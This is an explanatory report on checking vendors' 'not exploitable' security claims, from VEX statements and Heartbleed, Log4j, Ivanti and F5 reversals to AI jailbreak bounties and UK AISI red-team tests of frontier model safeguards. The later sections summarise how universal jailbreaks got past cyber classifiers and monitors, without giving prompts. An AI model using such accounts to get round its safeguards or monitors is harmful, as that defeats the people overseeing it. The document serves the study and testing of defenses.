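Example Company could have given other reasons for the same "not affected" status. If it had stated that ABC contains the class but never runs it, the customer could disprove this by catching the class in use, but a month of normal operation in which the class did not run would prove little. A statement that ABC filters out malicious input would be even harder to check, because the customer would have to test the filter against unpublished attacks.

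### A proof that attackers gain almost nothing

In rare cases a maker could offer a mathematical proof that a flaw is not exploitable. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives one for a small program, along with a theory of what an exploit is.

The theory starts with the machine the programmer meant to build, which has a set of valid states and moves between them in response to input. The actual program simulates that machine on an ordinary computer, whose memory can also hold a huge number of arrangements that match no valid state. Dullien calls these weird states. If a bug lets an attacker push the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its normal operations to data that no longer make sense, and each further input triggers another operation. The attacker is in effect programming an accidental computer, the weird machine, whose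 instructions are those operations. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security rule of the intended machine.

Anyone who says a flaw isn't exploitable is therefore claiming that no program for the weird machine can do harm. Nobody designed or documented that machine, which may be why experts so often get this wrong. Dullien mentions memory errors in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server that much of the field thought were harmless until someone exploited them.

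Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. Anyone who sends a correct password receives its secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The security rule is that nobody can do better than guessing, so an attacker who makes n requests should obtain another user's secret with a probability of at most n/2³².

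The attacker in this model can once, at any moment, pause the program and flip any one bit in its memory. Seven memory cells are exempt because they represent the processor's registers, which errors seldom corrupt. The attacker can't change the program's instructions, which are stored separately from its data.

Dullien wrote two versions of the server. The first stores the pairs in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. The attacker flips one bit in an address, which makes the server read the wrong cells as an entry. After a few ordinary requests, the server returns the other user's secret. The second version stores the pairs at fixed positions in a flat array, so it has no stored addresses to corrupt. A flipped bit can change the stored pairs in only five ways. Three lead to another valid state, and the attacker either could have reached the same result with ordinary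 requests or gains nothing from it. The other two create a weird state, such as two entries with the same password, but Dullien proved that it produces no output that an ordinary attacker couldn't also obtain.

An attacker who can't flip bits can thus match one who can by making at most 10,000 more requests, roughly the number needed to fill the array and empty it again. Those requests are equivalent to 10,000 extra guesses, so the flip raises the attacker's chance of success by at most 10,000/2³², or about one in 430,000.

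This result has the same form as the inequality for safeguard claims, with every term filled in. The system v is a 45-line program, A is an attacker who can flip one bit, and T is obtaining the secret. The number of requests replaces the time period t. The baseline is the same attacker without the bit flip, and e is about one in 430,000.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can flip two bits or overwrite a whole block of memory, as some real bugs allow. It also assumes that the server is secure when nobody corrupts its memory. A maker would find it very hard to prove anything similar about a commercial product, which may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Dullien expects flaws that can't be exploited to be the exception when attackers have enough time to prepare.

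### What VEX leaves open

A VEX statement doesn't have to include evidence, such as a proof or test result. Its author may explain how they reached the conclusion, but the label "vulnerable code not in execute path" satisfies the rules whether an engineer traced every call or guessed. Zhou and colleagues describe VEX as "merely a communication format rather than an analysis engine".

Judging whether a flaw affects a product is slow and uncertain. In *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), five people with experience in software security judged whether known flaws affected real open-source projects, spending about 30 minutes on each case. When all five judged the same 15 cases independently, their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion and review, they classed 70.7% of the final 75 cases as not affected, mostly because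 the product couldn't reach the vulnerable code. The cases came from popular projects whose developers had already responded to a reported flaw, so the percentage may differ elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues then gave the same cases to AI agents. GPT-5.5 cost about a dollar per case and got the status right 89.3% of the time. It missed 27% of the projects that were affected, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 12%. Both models identified the status more accurately than the reason for it. Newer models would probably do better, but if a maker published an agent's answer without checking it, customers might see the same label they would see if an expert had spent a day on the case.

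Anyone may issue a statement. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) lists makers, open-source developers, researchers, regulators, auditors and others as possible issuers. Readers commonly treat a maker as the authority on its own product, but CISA leaves readers to decide whom to trust. If a researcher and a maker publish opposite statements about the same flaw, the format has no way to settle the dispute. A signature would show who wrote each statement but not which one is right. According to OpenSSF, many companies don't have signatures to check and trust a file because of where they found it.

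Statements don't expire. An author can confirm an old one by updating its timestamp, but otherwise readers can't tell whether it is still true or the author has forgotten it.

The CISA documents do not create any liability for issuing a VEX statement. The author is "responsible for the content", but the requirements set no penalty for a false statement and no compensation for customers who relied on it. In most cases CISA treats the choice to issue one as a business decision. Any legal duty has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

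### Formats and guidance in 2026

Makers can write the same information in several file formats. One is the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards body OASIS, which covers security advisories in general and has a profile for VEX. Red Hat, openSUSE and Microsoft publish their statements in this format. Version 2.0 is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153. OASIS released the second committee draft of the next version, *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), on February 25 and invited public comments.

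OpenVEX is a simpler format meant to fit into the work of open-source projects. Its developers called the specification a draft but considered it usable, and they hoped to release version 1.0 in 2023. Tools for Docker and the Go programming language support it anyway.

CycloneDX is mainly a format for component lists (SBOMs), but it also lets a maker include VEX statements in the list. CISA cites the December 2025 edition of the standard. Combining the two can be awkward because a component list describes one build, while a vulnerability's status can change at any time. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) reports finding few tools that process this kind of VEX data automatically and no real component lists that contain any.

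Use of VEX is growing slowly. Cisco's contracts now require suppliers to provide it, but in January OpenSSF wrote that VEX still "feels more like a promise than a practice". Some official tools for checking CSAF files miss logical errors, and smaller companies struggle to build software to manage the files.

The latest official guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on July 29 with 17 partner organizations from the United States and abroad. It recommends using VEX and CSAF alongside component lists but doesn't revise the VEX fields from 2023. It leaves matching component lists with such advisories to future work and excludes from its scope ways of confirming that a list is accurate and complete. A maker can therefore follow the guidance in full and still state "component not present" based on a list nobody has checked.

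## How "not exploitable" claims are checked and withdrawn

A maker can publish a "not affected" statement without showing evidence, so people often discover mistakes only when a researcher or an attacker exploits the flaw. The maker then has to withdraw the claim, and everyone who relied on it has to learn of the change. This has taken from nine hours to more than five months.

### Heartbleed and the private keys

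When Heartbleed became public on April 7, 2014, it was clear that attackers could read passwords from a server's memory, but less clear whether they could also get its private key, the secret number a website uses to prove its identity. If the key is stolen, the thief can impersonate the site even after the owner fixes the bug, so the owner has to revoke the site's certificate, the public document that confirms the key belongs to the site, and get a new one. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, warned that revoking and reissuing certificates at its scale could break the system that handles them.

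On April 11, Cloudflare wrote in *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) that stealing keys from most servers running NGINX, a popular web server program, was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible". Cloudflare had attacked its own test server, searched gigabytes of the memory it returned and found no key. Its explanation was that Heartbleed reads at most 64 kilobytes, upward from the address where the attacker's message is stored, while NGINX loads the key at a low address when it starts. In Cloudflare's tests, every later message was stored above the key.

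Cloudflare did not treat this as proof. It set up a server with the flaw left in, invited anyone to steal the key, and began replacing its customers' certificates as a precaution. About nine hours later, a software engineer, Fedor Indutny, submitted the key. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that Indutny had sent at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, succeeded 50 minutes later with about 100,000 requests.

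Cloudflare had wrongly assumed that the key stayed where NGINX put it. It later explained that OpenSSL makes temporary copies of parts of the key when using it, including one of the two secret prime numbers, which is enough to work out the rest. OpenSSL left these copies in memory, where some ended up close enough to incoming messages for Heartbleed to read them. Such copies are more common on a busy server. Cloudflare's test server had much less traffic than the challenge server, so the original test was poorly suited to finding the leak, and repeating it did not fix that.

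People also made the attack much easier, so an estimate based on Indutny's 2.5 million requests would have greatly overstated the effort needed. Rubin Xu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, used a mathematical method to rebuild the key from fragments, and needed only the first 50 blocks of memory that the server returned. After five days and more than 75 million attacks, Cloudflare estimated that a dedicated attacker could get a key from a vulnerable server within two hours.

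Cloudflare put a correction at the top of its post, starting by admitting it had been wrong, and left the original reasoning below. It named the first two people whose attacks succeeded and advised every affected site to replace its keys. Within eleven days of Heartbleed becoming public, it had replaced every certificate it managed. Cloudflare had earlier emailed customers that it was "unable to replicate" a leak. The copy of that email published as *message from cloudfare concerning heartbleed* (2014) has an update about the successful attacks, but Cloudflare could not edit the emails it had already sent.

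Many sites never acted on the advice. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the old private key, so their new certificates gave no protection.

### The second Log4j flaw

Log4Shell let attackers send text that made Log4j contact a server they chose and run code from it. Version 2.15.0 was supposed to stop this, partly by limiting such lookups to the local machine. On December 14, 2021, *CVE-2021-45046* (Grabowski, 2021), a notice from the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, reported that the fix was incomplete in some unusual configurations. The notice described the remaining danger as denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or hang. It rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10 on the CVSS scale and recommended version 2.16.0, which fixed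 it.

The low score made sense only if the limit on lookups worked, and the security company Praetorian soon found that it didn't. In *Log4j 2.15.0 stills allows for exfiltration of sensitive data*, Praetorian warned customers that an attacker could extract data in certain circumstances, but withheld the details, which it had sent to Apache. Praetorian researcher Anthony Weems told the news site Dark Reading that Apache's description of the limit was incorrect (*Original Fix for Log4j Flaw Fails to Fully Protect Against DoS Attacks*). On December 16, GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company, reported a cause to Apache. The code that checked an address and the code that connected to it could read the same text differently, so an outside server could pass as the local machine.

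Apache raised the score to 9.0 and the rating to Critical on December 17, three days after its first notice, according to scaveza's report for the security company Tenable, *Apache Revises CVE-2021-45046 Severity, Log4j 2.16.0 Still the Recommended Fix*. Researchers had at first shown remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine, only on macOS. Apache later added three versions of Linux. Its security page records the old and new scores, the change of title and the workarounds Apache no longer trusts, and it credits the people who found the additional attacks. Apache also corrected an earlier claim that a logging pattern was vulnerable when it wasn't.

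Other records changed later or not at all. NIST raised the flaw's score in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on December 21, according to SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability*. In January 2026, Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-45046 log* still listed the flaw as a medium-severity denial of service.

The wrong description did less harm than it might have because the fix was already available. Anyone who installed version 2.16.0 on December 14 was protected against code execution, even though Apache had not yet recognized that risk. People who saw the score of 3.7 and put off the upgrade were still in danger.

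### Two later cases: Ivanti and F5

In February 2025 Ivanti fixed a memory error in Connect Secure, a device that lets employees connect to their company's network remotely. An attacker could overflow a piece of memory, but only with periods and digits. Ivanti therefore determined the error "not to be exploitable as remote code execution", according to the company's statement in ITPro's *Hackers are targeting Ivanti VPN users again*. It also decided that the error didn't count as denial of service, and treated it as an ordinary product bug.

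The character limit made an attack harder but not impossible. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, traced exploitation back to mid-March. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant thought a group linked to China had probably studied the February update and worked out how to run code on devices that lacked it. Ivanti acknowledged the attacks on April 3, 51 days after the repair, according to the dates in Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025). The error now had a CVE and, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-016* (2025), a severity score of 9.0. CISA's *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure & ZTA Gateways* (2025) noted that two other Ivanti products would not get their patches until later in April.

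Anyone, including attackers, could compare the old and new code to see what Ivanti's update had changed. But customers who relied on Ivanti's classification had no reason to think the update was urgent.

F5, another maker of network devices, did disclose its flaw but underestimated it. In October 2025 it published CVE-2025-53521, which affects a product that controls access to companies' applications. F5 originally wrote that certain traffic could stop the device's main traffic-handling process, a description preserved in Rapid7's *BIG-IP APM vulnerability CVE-2025-53521* (2025). In March 2026 F5 reclassified the flaw as remote code execution because of new information. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) reports that its CVSS 3.1 score rose from 7.5 to 9.8.

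F5's *Security Insights* notes that the company updated its advisory on March 27, which was more than five months after the first one. The public CVE record, MITRE's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), now lists a stack-based buffer overflow, a memory error that can let an attacker run code. The record contains no reason for the original classification. F5 uses it to thank the Dutch company Schuberg Philis, the security company Fox-IT and the Dutch national cyber security centre, among others, for helping to investigate.

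The October patch still worked, but experts in SC Media's *F5 BIG-IP APM DoS bug exploited as an RCE* said many security teams had never made it a priority. One of them, Ben Ronallo of the software security company Black Duck, warned that organizations that had put off fixing the flaw because it was "only a DoS" might have exposed themselves to greater risk. Patching also could not remove an intruder already inside. NCSC Ireland's *F5 BIG-IP Vulnerability Reclassified as RCE, Under Exploitation* (2026) warned that attacks might have begun before the October patch and advised customers to check their devices for signs of a break-in.

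### How makers and agencies publish corrections

A maker corrects a VEX statement by issuing a new version of the document. The fictional Example Company would have needed to do this for its Log4Shell statement, which relied on having removed the vulnerable class, JndiLookup. Apache recommended removing that class but later warned that this fixes only one of the two bugs covered by the Log4Shell CVE. Attackers might still be able to crash the program or expose private data in its logs.

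After reading that warning, Example Company should raise the document's version from 1 to 2, update the timestamp and change the status to "under investigation". This withdraws the assurance immediately, before the company knows whether its product is vulnerable. Its engineers can then find out whether the product still processes lookups in logged text. They would then change the status to "affected", with instructions for customers, or back to "not affected", with a better reason. Customers' scanners will keep hiding the alert until they fetch version 2.

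A flaw's CVE record reaches more people than one maker's statement. Many makers, including F5, assign CVEs for their own products and write the records. F5 published the original description of its flaw and later replaced it. CISA adds its own section to some records, and in F5's it noted that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The record shows when F5 first published it and last changed it, but not the earlier text. NVD's *CVE-2021-45046*, on the second Log4j flaw, has a fuller history that includes old and new descriptions. Public agencies that write their own advisories can also log their changes. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-067* (2021), on Log4j, went through eleven versions in seven weeks, each with a date and a short note on what had changed.

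Researchers often report a flaw to the maker privately before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure, so that the maker can prepare a fix. When a flaw affects many makers, or one maker doesn't respond, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can act as an intermediary. It normally publishes 45 days after the first attempt to contact the maker, whether or not a fix exists, though it can change the period. The deadline prevents a maker from keeping a report secret indefinitely.

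Early notice also gives some organizations an advantage over others. Cloudflare was one of the few told about Heartbleed early, and it patched its servers about a week before the public announcement. To help protect everyone else while the technical details were still private, Praetorian told the public to upgrade and gave the details only to Apache.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have used, and US federal civilian agencies must deal with each one by a deadline. CISA added the F5 flaw on March 27, 2026, and gave agencies until March 30, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database. An entry refutes any claim that nobody can exploit the flaw, although a particular product may still be unaffected. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence. GCVE dates the second Log4j flaw's entry to May 1, 2023, more than 16 months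 after researchers had shown how to run code with it.

### Why a severity score is not a probability

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, combines how easy a flaw is to attack with how much damage an attack would do. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try. The scores for the second Log4j flaw make this clear. Version 3.1 of the standard calculates the part for ease of attack by multiplying a constant by four values:

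8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.2

The values mean that the attack can work over a network, is complex, needs no account, and requires no action by a user. Apache left all four unchanged when it revised the score. The part of the score that measures damage rose from about 1.4, for a limited loss of availability, to about 6.0, for a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

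- The first score was 2.2 + 1.4, which the standard rounds up to 3.7.
- The second was (2.2 + 6.0) × 1.08, which it rounds up to 9.0. The factor of 1.08 applies because Apache now judged that an attack could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

The score therefore more than doubled while the rated difficulty of the attack stayed the same.

Red Hat's *CVE-2021-45046* accepts most of Apache's revised assessment but not the judgment that the attack can spread, so the formula gives a score of 8.1. Red Hat still rated the flaw's impact as only Moderate, because an application is unlikely to pass text controlled by an attacker to the vulnerable setting. Alvaro Muñoz, whose team at GitHub had bypassed the 2.15.0 protections on macOS, said in The Stack's *Bug in Log4j 2.15.0* that many deployed applications contained the flaw but attackers couldn't exploit them because of how they were configured.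 The maker of such an application could correctly state "not affected" even though the flaw has a score of 9.0.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attempts to exploit a flaw will be observed anywhere within the next 30 days. VulDB's *CVE-2025-53521 in F5 BIG-IP APM* lists an EPSS value of about 0.19 for the F5 flaw, next to a note that attackers were already using it. This one case can't show whether EPSS is well calibrated, because events with a 19% probability sometimes happen. But a security team that knows of current attacks should act on that knowledge rather than the forecast. EPSS also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is on a particular customer's systems.

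Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon developed with CISA, replaces the number with a decision. In CISA's version, an organization answers a few questions, including whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. For the F5 flaw, CISA answered "active", "yes" and "total". The organization also considers how much its own work and the public's well-being depend on the system, then follows a decision tree to one of four responses, from monitoring the flaw to acting as soon as possible. Two organizations can therefore agree on the facts about a flaw and still reach different decisions.

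### How often the claims are wrong

The four reversals can't provide an error rate, since they are known only because the claims failed. A flaw that a maker dismissed rarely makes the news if it turns out to be harmless. An error rate has to come from a sample that also includes correct claims.

Such samples need care, because most "not affected" statements would be right even if they were guesses. In the cases that Shi and colleagues used to test AI agents, answering "not affected" every time would have been right about seven times in ten but would have missed every dangerous case. To judge how far they can rely on these statements, customers therefore need to know what share of the "not affected" answers are wrong, not the overall accuracy. If every case was either affected or not affected, the results imply that about one in ten of GPT-5.5's "not affected" answers was wrong.

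The rate for statements from human experts could be higher or lower, and it probably also depends on which justification the experts give. The verdicts that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski disproved by running the programs were claims about every path through the code. Cloudflare's claim similarly depended on every place where a key might end up in memory.

Experts also overestimate danger. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts had predicted. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* quotes the board as calling this "somewhat surprising". The finding covers only the first months, and CISA's later catalogue entry for the second Log4j flaw records its use in ransomware attacks.

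### What made corrections work

Outsiders could run the software that Cloudflare and Apache had made claims about, and they quickly refuted both claims. OpenSSL and Log4j are open source, and Cloudflare had even supplied a target. Ivanti and F5 sell commercial devices whose code outsiders can't inspect as easily, and both companies corrected their claims only after attacks had begun. Four cases are too few to show that openness made the difference, but it let far more people look for mistakes before someone abused them.

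Because CVE-2021-45046 kept its number when Apache changed the description from denial of service to code execution, a company that had listed its affected systems on December 14 could use the same list on December 17 and move the flaw to the top of its queue. Ivanti's customers had only an update that fixed a bug in February, with no numbered warning to look up.

In all four cases, customers could also act on the correction. Apache, Ivanti and F5 could each direct customers to a numbered version that fixed the flaw and was already available for the products at the center of the case. Cloudflare told site owners to update OpenSSL and replace their keys. Without a fix, attackers would have learned from the correction where to look while customers remained exposed.

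Cloudflare's challenge also let anyone check who had succeeded without trusting the company's judgment. A website's public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone could confirm in moments that a contestant had found one of those primes by checking that it divided the public number exactly. The server ran a known version of OpenSSL, so later contestants could attack the same flaw that Indutny had used. Customers of a hosted service can seldom repeat a test like this, because the operator can change the system between attempts.

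## What failed attacks on a hosted model show

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so outsiders can attack its safeguards but can't inspect them. The developer usually supports its safeguard claim with red-teaming results, reporting that few or no attackers got past the safeguards. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that a bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing".

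Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the tests in more detail. The company wrote a series of attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware or compromising a target system, and challenged most of its testers to make the model complete them. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could complete most of these tasks, so when a tester failed, it was probably because the safeguards worked and not because the task was too hard for the model. Many testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself.

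| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, later some steps of longer attacks |
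| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Five days adapting an earlier approach, about five on another | An exploit for a Firefox vulnerability and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
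| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

### What a run of failures allows

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of producing a universal jailbreak and that the attempts are independent, like throws of a die. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

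(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true success rate were higher than 3/n, n attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

For the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty, the bound is 0.00003, or about one success in 33,000 attempts. At that rate, a million later attempts would produce 30 universal jailbreaks on average. To bring the bound down to one in a million, Anthropic would need three million failed attempts. If the true rate is at the bound, a second bounty of the same size has a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and the same applies to repeating any test of this kind. The first bounty's result is also consistent with a true rate of zero.

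There is much less evidence about Fable 5 itself. The 2,000 private submissions give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, or 1,500 successes in a million attempts. The 100,000 public attempts were all on the stand-in. The stand-in's safeguards are not identical to Fable 5's because one part, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, must be trained separately for each model. Anthropic acknowledges this in the system card, but its launch announcement cites the 1,000 hours without mentioning the stand-in.

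An earlier Anthropic trial shows that a clean result guarantees little. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, that result allowed for up to one success per 1,000 hours. Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week in February 2025, and 339 people attacked it for an estimated 3,700 hours, enough for up to 3.7 successes at that rate. Four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The revised version refused fewer harmless requests than the first, so the second test wasn't an exact repetition, but it still showed that the first result shouldn't be read as proof that nobody could succeed.

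### Why attempts are not like throws of a die

The 3/n rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But attackers try variations on their own ideas and learn from the results.

The public bounty's 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours average 36 seconds each. At that pace, many were probably small variations on an attempt that had just failed, and such variations test little more than the original idea. If the attempts contained only 500 different ideas, the upper bound on the next idea's chance of success would be 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 200 times the bound for a single attempt.

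Attackers learn as they work, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. UK AISI's team got answers to single questions within a few hours, then spent about two more days extending the approach to longer tasks. In those tasks, it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. The team couldn't yet produce complete attacks reliably, and it was still changing its approach when Fable 5 went on sale. A count of failed attempts up to that point would not have shown how close the team was getting.

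A successful attack also makes later ones more likely to succeed, because someone who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it until the developer blocks it. The time to the first success is therefore a better measure of a safeguard than the share of attempts that succeed.

Percentages can mislead for a similar reason. An overall success rate of 1% could mean that every harmful request gets through once in a hundred tries, or that one request in a hundred gets through every time. Poireault reported that after the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99% and failures were random, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through. If the same few requests always got through, an attacker who knew them would need only one try.

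*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three AI models checked every apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concluded that the remaining weakness was larger than overall figures suggest. The requests covered ten categories of harm, so the results don't measure the cyber safeguards alone.

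### Who decides what counts as a success

The developer normally defines what counts as a successful attack, and that definition can determine the reported result. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that outside organizations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long tasks in which the model uses tools by itself, though UK AISI had made progress toward one. The limit to long tasks is reasonable, since a serious cyberattack takes many steps. But readers who remember only "no universal jailbreaks" wouldn't guess that a government team had obtained harmful answers within hours.

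Anthropic also discounts some of the successes, noting that the two jailbreaks in the public bounty worked on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. It gives a similar reason for not treating the 5% of tasks that its automated attacker completed as a sign of significant weakness. This may be right, and borderline tasks might be the hardest to block because they look the most innocent. 10a Labs found that the classifiers recognized the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces of it appeared together, which suggests that more obviously malicious work would be easier to catch. Results for each task would let outsiders check whether the successes were confined to the more harmless tasks.

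The definition of a jailbreak is disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

In September Anthropic used a different definition, stating in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the top level of the five-level severity scale that Anthropic drafted in July, a jailbreak one level lower would be consistent with this claim. On that scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools normally gets the lowest rating, even if it works on every task, so a universal jailbreak could refute the June claim without affecting the September one.

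### Tests in which the attackers succeeded

UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final version's effectiveness, so the test provided no independent evidence that the repair worked.

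UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and reported the jailbreaks it found, and OpenAI improved the system in response. OpenAI's system card reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact, judging by public tests of attack skills. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones.

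OpenAI had given the testers help that ordinary attackers don't get. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and the classifiers' verdicts during testing. An outsider would probably need longer than a few hours to find the same jailbreaks, though nobody has published how much longer. OpenAI had gone further in its work with UK AISI on biological safeguards, supplying unreleased prototypes and switching off some safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could examine individual parts.

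Participants in Anthropic's bounties had no access to the API, the interface through which programs use the model, so they could do little to automate their attacks. They also couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Real attackers can often do both, so the bounties may make the safeguards look stronger than they are. In general, a failed attack is better evidence for the safeguards if the testers had more help than real attackers would have, and a successful attack is better evidence against them if the testers had less.

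OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 processor hours, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made repairs.

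That zero applies to one known attack. People at UK AISI, and at four private organizations that tested the system for more than a month, used methods that the automated search may not have covered. Computing time measures how hard OpenAI searched, but not what share of the possible jailbreaks the search could have found.

UK AISI's attacks took six hours on GPT-5.5 and more than two days, without a complete success, on Fable 5. The institute warned in the Fable 5 system card that the effort involved doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of long task.

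### Results for newer models

OpenAI put more work into training GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused on these tests therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. OpenAI also retested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Retesting can show that earlier jailbreaks still fail, but someone with new ideas has to come up with new attacks. The improvement also may not last, because GPT-6.2 Astra became less resistant during development.

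Anthropic's September claim about Fable 5.1 may have been based on less independent testing than its June claim. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that UK AISI had, for the first time, been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. If UK AISI also had no chance to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, the team that had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in June did not test the September claim.

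In November Anthropic described the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as "strong". The June results can't establish this, because they came from an earlier version of the system.

### The record of broken defenses

Researchers have often published defenses that withstood their own attacks but later failed against other people's. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making small changes to a picture. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and a seventh partly.

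Many researchers began attacking their own defenses with methods designed for each one, but Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry still got past all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers introducing those defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

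These numbers are not failure rates for commercial products, because the researchers chose which defenses to attack, most were research prototypes, and nobody could close the attackers' accounts. A company that combines several safeguards with monitoring may do much better. But the record is a strong reason to discount developers' tests of their own defenses. Developers can't test against an attack they haven't thought of, and they have usually already fixed whatever their own attacks found. A failed attack by a skilled outsider who wants to succeed is stronger evidence that a defense works, particularly if that person has broken similar systems before.

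### Does a higher cost protect anyone?

Developers can reply that an attack that takes days is much less dangerous than one that takes minutes. Anthropic states in its system card, more precisely than in its launch announcement, that it expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI's results are roughly consistent with this for long tasks, though its testing ended too early to show when the safeguards would have failed.

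There is also evidence that jailbreaking takes more effort than it used to. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The comparison covers only two models, and UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show that an expert team could still succeed within hours in 2026.

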